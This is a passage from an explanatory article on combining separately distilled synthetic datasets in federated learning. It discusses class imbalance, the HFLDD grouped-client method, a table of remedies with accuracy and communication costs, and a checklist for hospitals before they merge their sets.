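Separate distillation can also leave the union with unequal numbers of images per class. At $\alpha=0.1$, one of the CIFAR-10 unions had 20 images in each of the five classes that both parties held and 10 in each of the others, while the joint set had 15 in every class. When Li and colleagues gave the joint set the same unequal counts, its advantage fell from 4.5 points to 1.0, and on a second split it fell from 5.4 to 3.4.

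Parties could avoid this by first agreeing on how many synthetic images each will make per class. A hospital that alone holds a class would make more images of it, and hospitals that share a class would split its images between them. They would need to send only a few class counts, and the total size would stay the same. The benefit of agreeing beforehand is an inference, because the experiment unbalanced the joint set and didn't balance the separate ones.

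*Dataset Distillation-based Hybrid Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces HFLDD, in which the server balances the classes by grouping clients that hold different ones. The members of each group send distilled images to a group head, and the heads run ordinary federated averaging on the nearly balanced data. With 100 clients that each held a single CIFAR-10 class, HFLDD reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 27.0% for federated averaging. With evenly mixed classes, it did slightly worse than some competing methods, which the team attributes to information lost in distillation.

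Most of the benefit comes from the grouping. On CIFAR-10, 40,000 training images were divided among 100 clients, so each client distilled 400 real images into 400 synthetic ones, which did not make its dataset any smaller. Each group member uploads about 1.2 MB. To reach 70% accuracy with evenly mixed data, all the clients together sent and received 2.0 GB, compared with 27.6 GB for federated averaging, mainly because only the group heads exchange network weights.

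| Remedy | Test | Comparison | With the remedy | Sent by each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared seeds (CollabDM) | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 52.9%, plain merging | 58.0% | up to 9 MB |
| Class totals with noise, ε = 10 | ImageNette, two classes per client | 35.8%, FedSD2C | 62.5% | 0.33 MB |
| Fitted class weights | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 45.5%, merged set unchanged | 45.7% | about 41 MB of gradients |
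| Grouped clients (HFLDD) | CIFAR-10, one class per client | 27.0%, federated averaging | 74.0% | 1.2 MB of images, plus network weights for heads |

### Checks before merging

- Ask how each party made its set, and be wary of images fitted to particular starting weights.
- Get the real number of records behind each class and weight the sets accordingly. Simply concatenating them gives a hospital with 1,000 scans as much influence as one with 50,000 if both send ten images per class.
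- Count the images per class in the planned union while the parties can still change their budgets.
- Train on the union and have every party test the network on its own held-out records, class by class. Good results for each set separately don't establish that the union works.
- Compare the result with the best single set and with a network from ordinary federated training, which is usually the closest available substitute for training on the pooled data.
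- Add up the privacy losses, since a patient treated at two hospitals may be in both sets.
- Retrain with each set left out in turn. If accuracy rises without one of them, ask its owner how they made it before using it.
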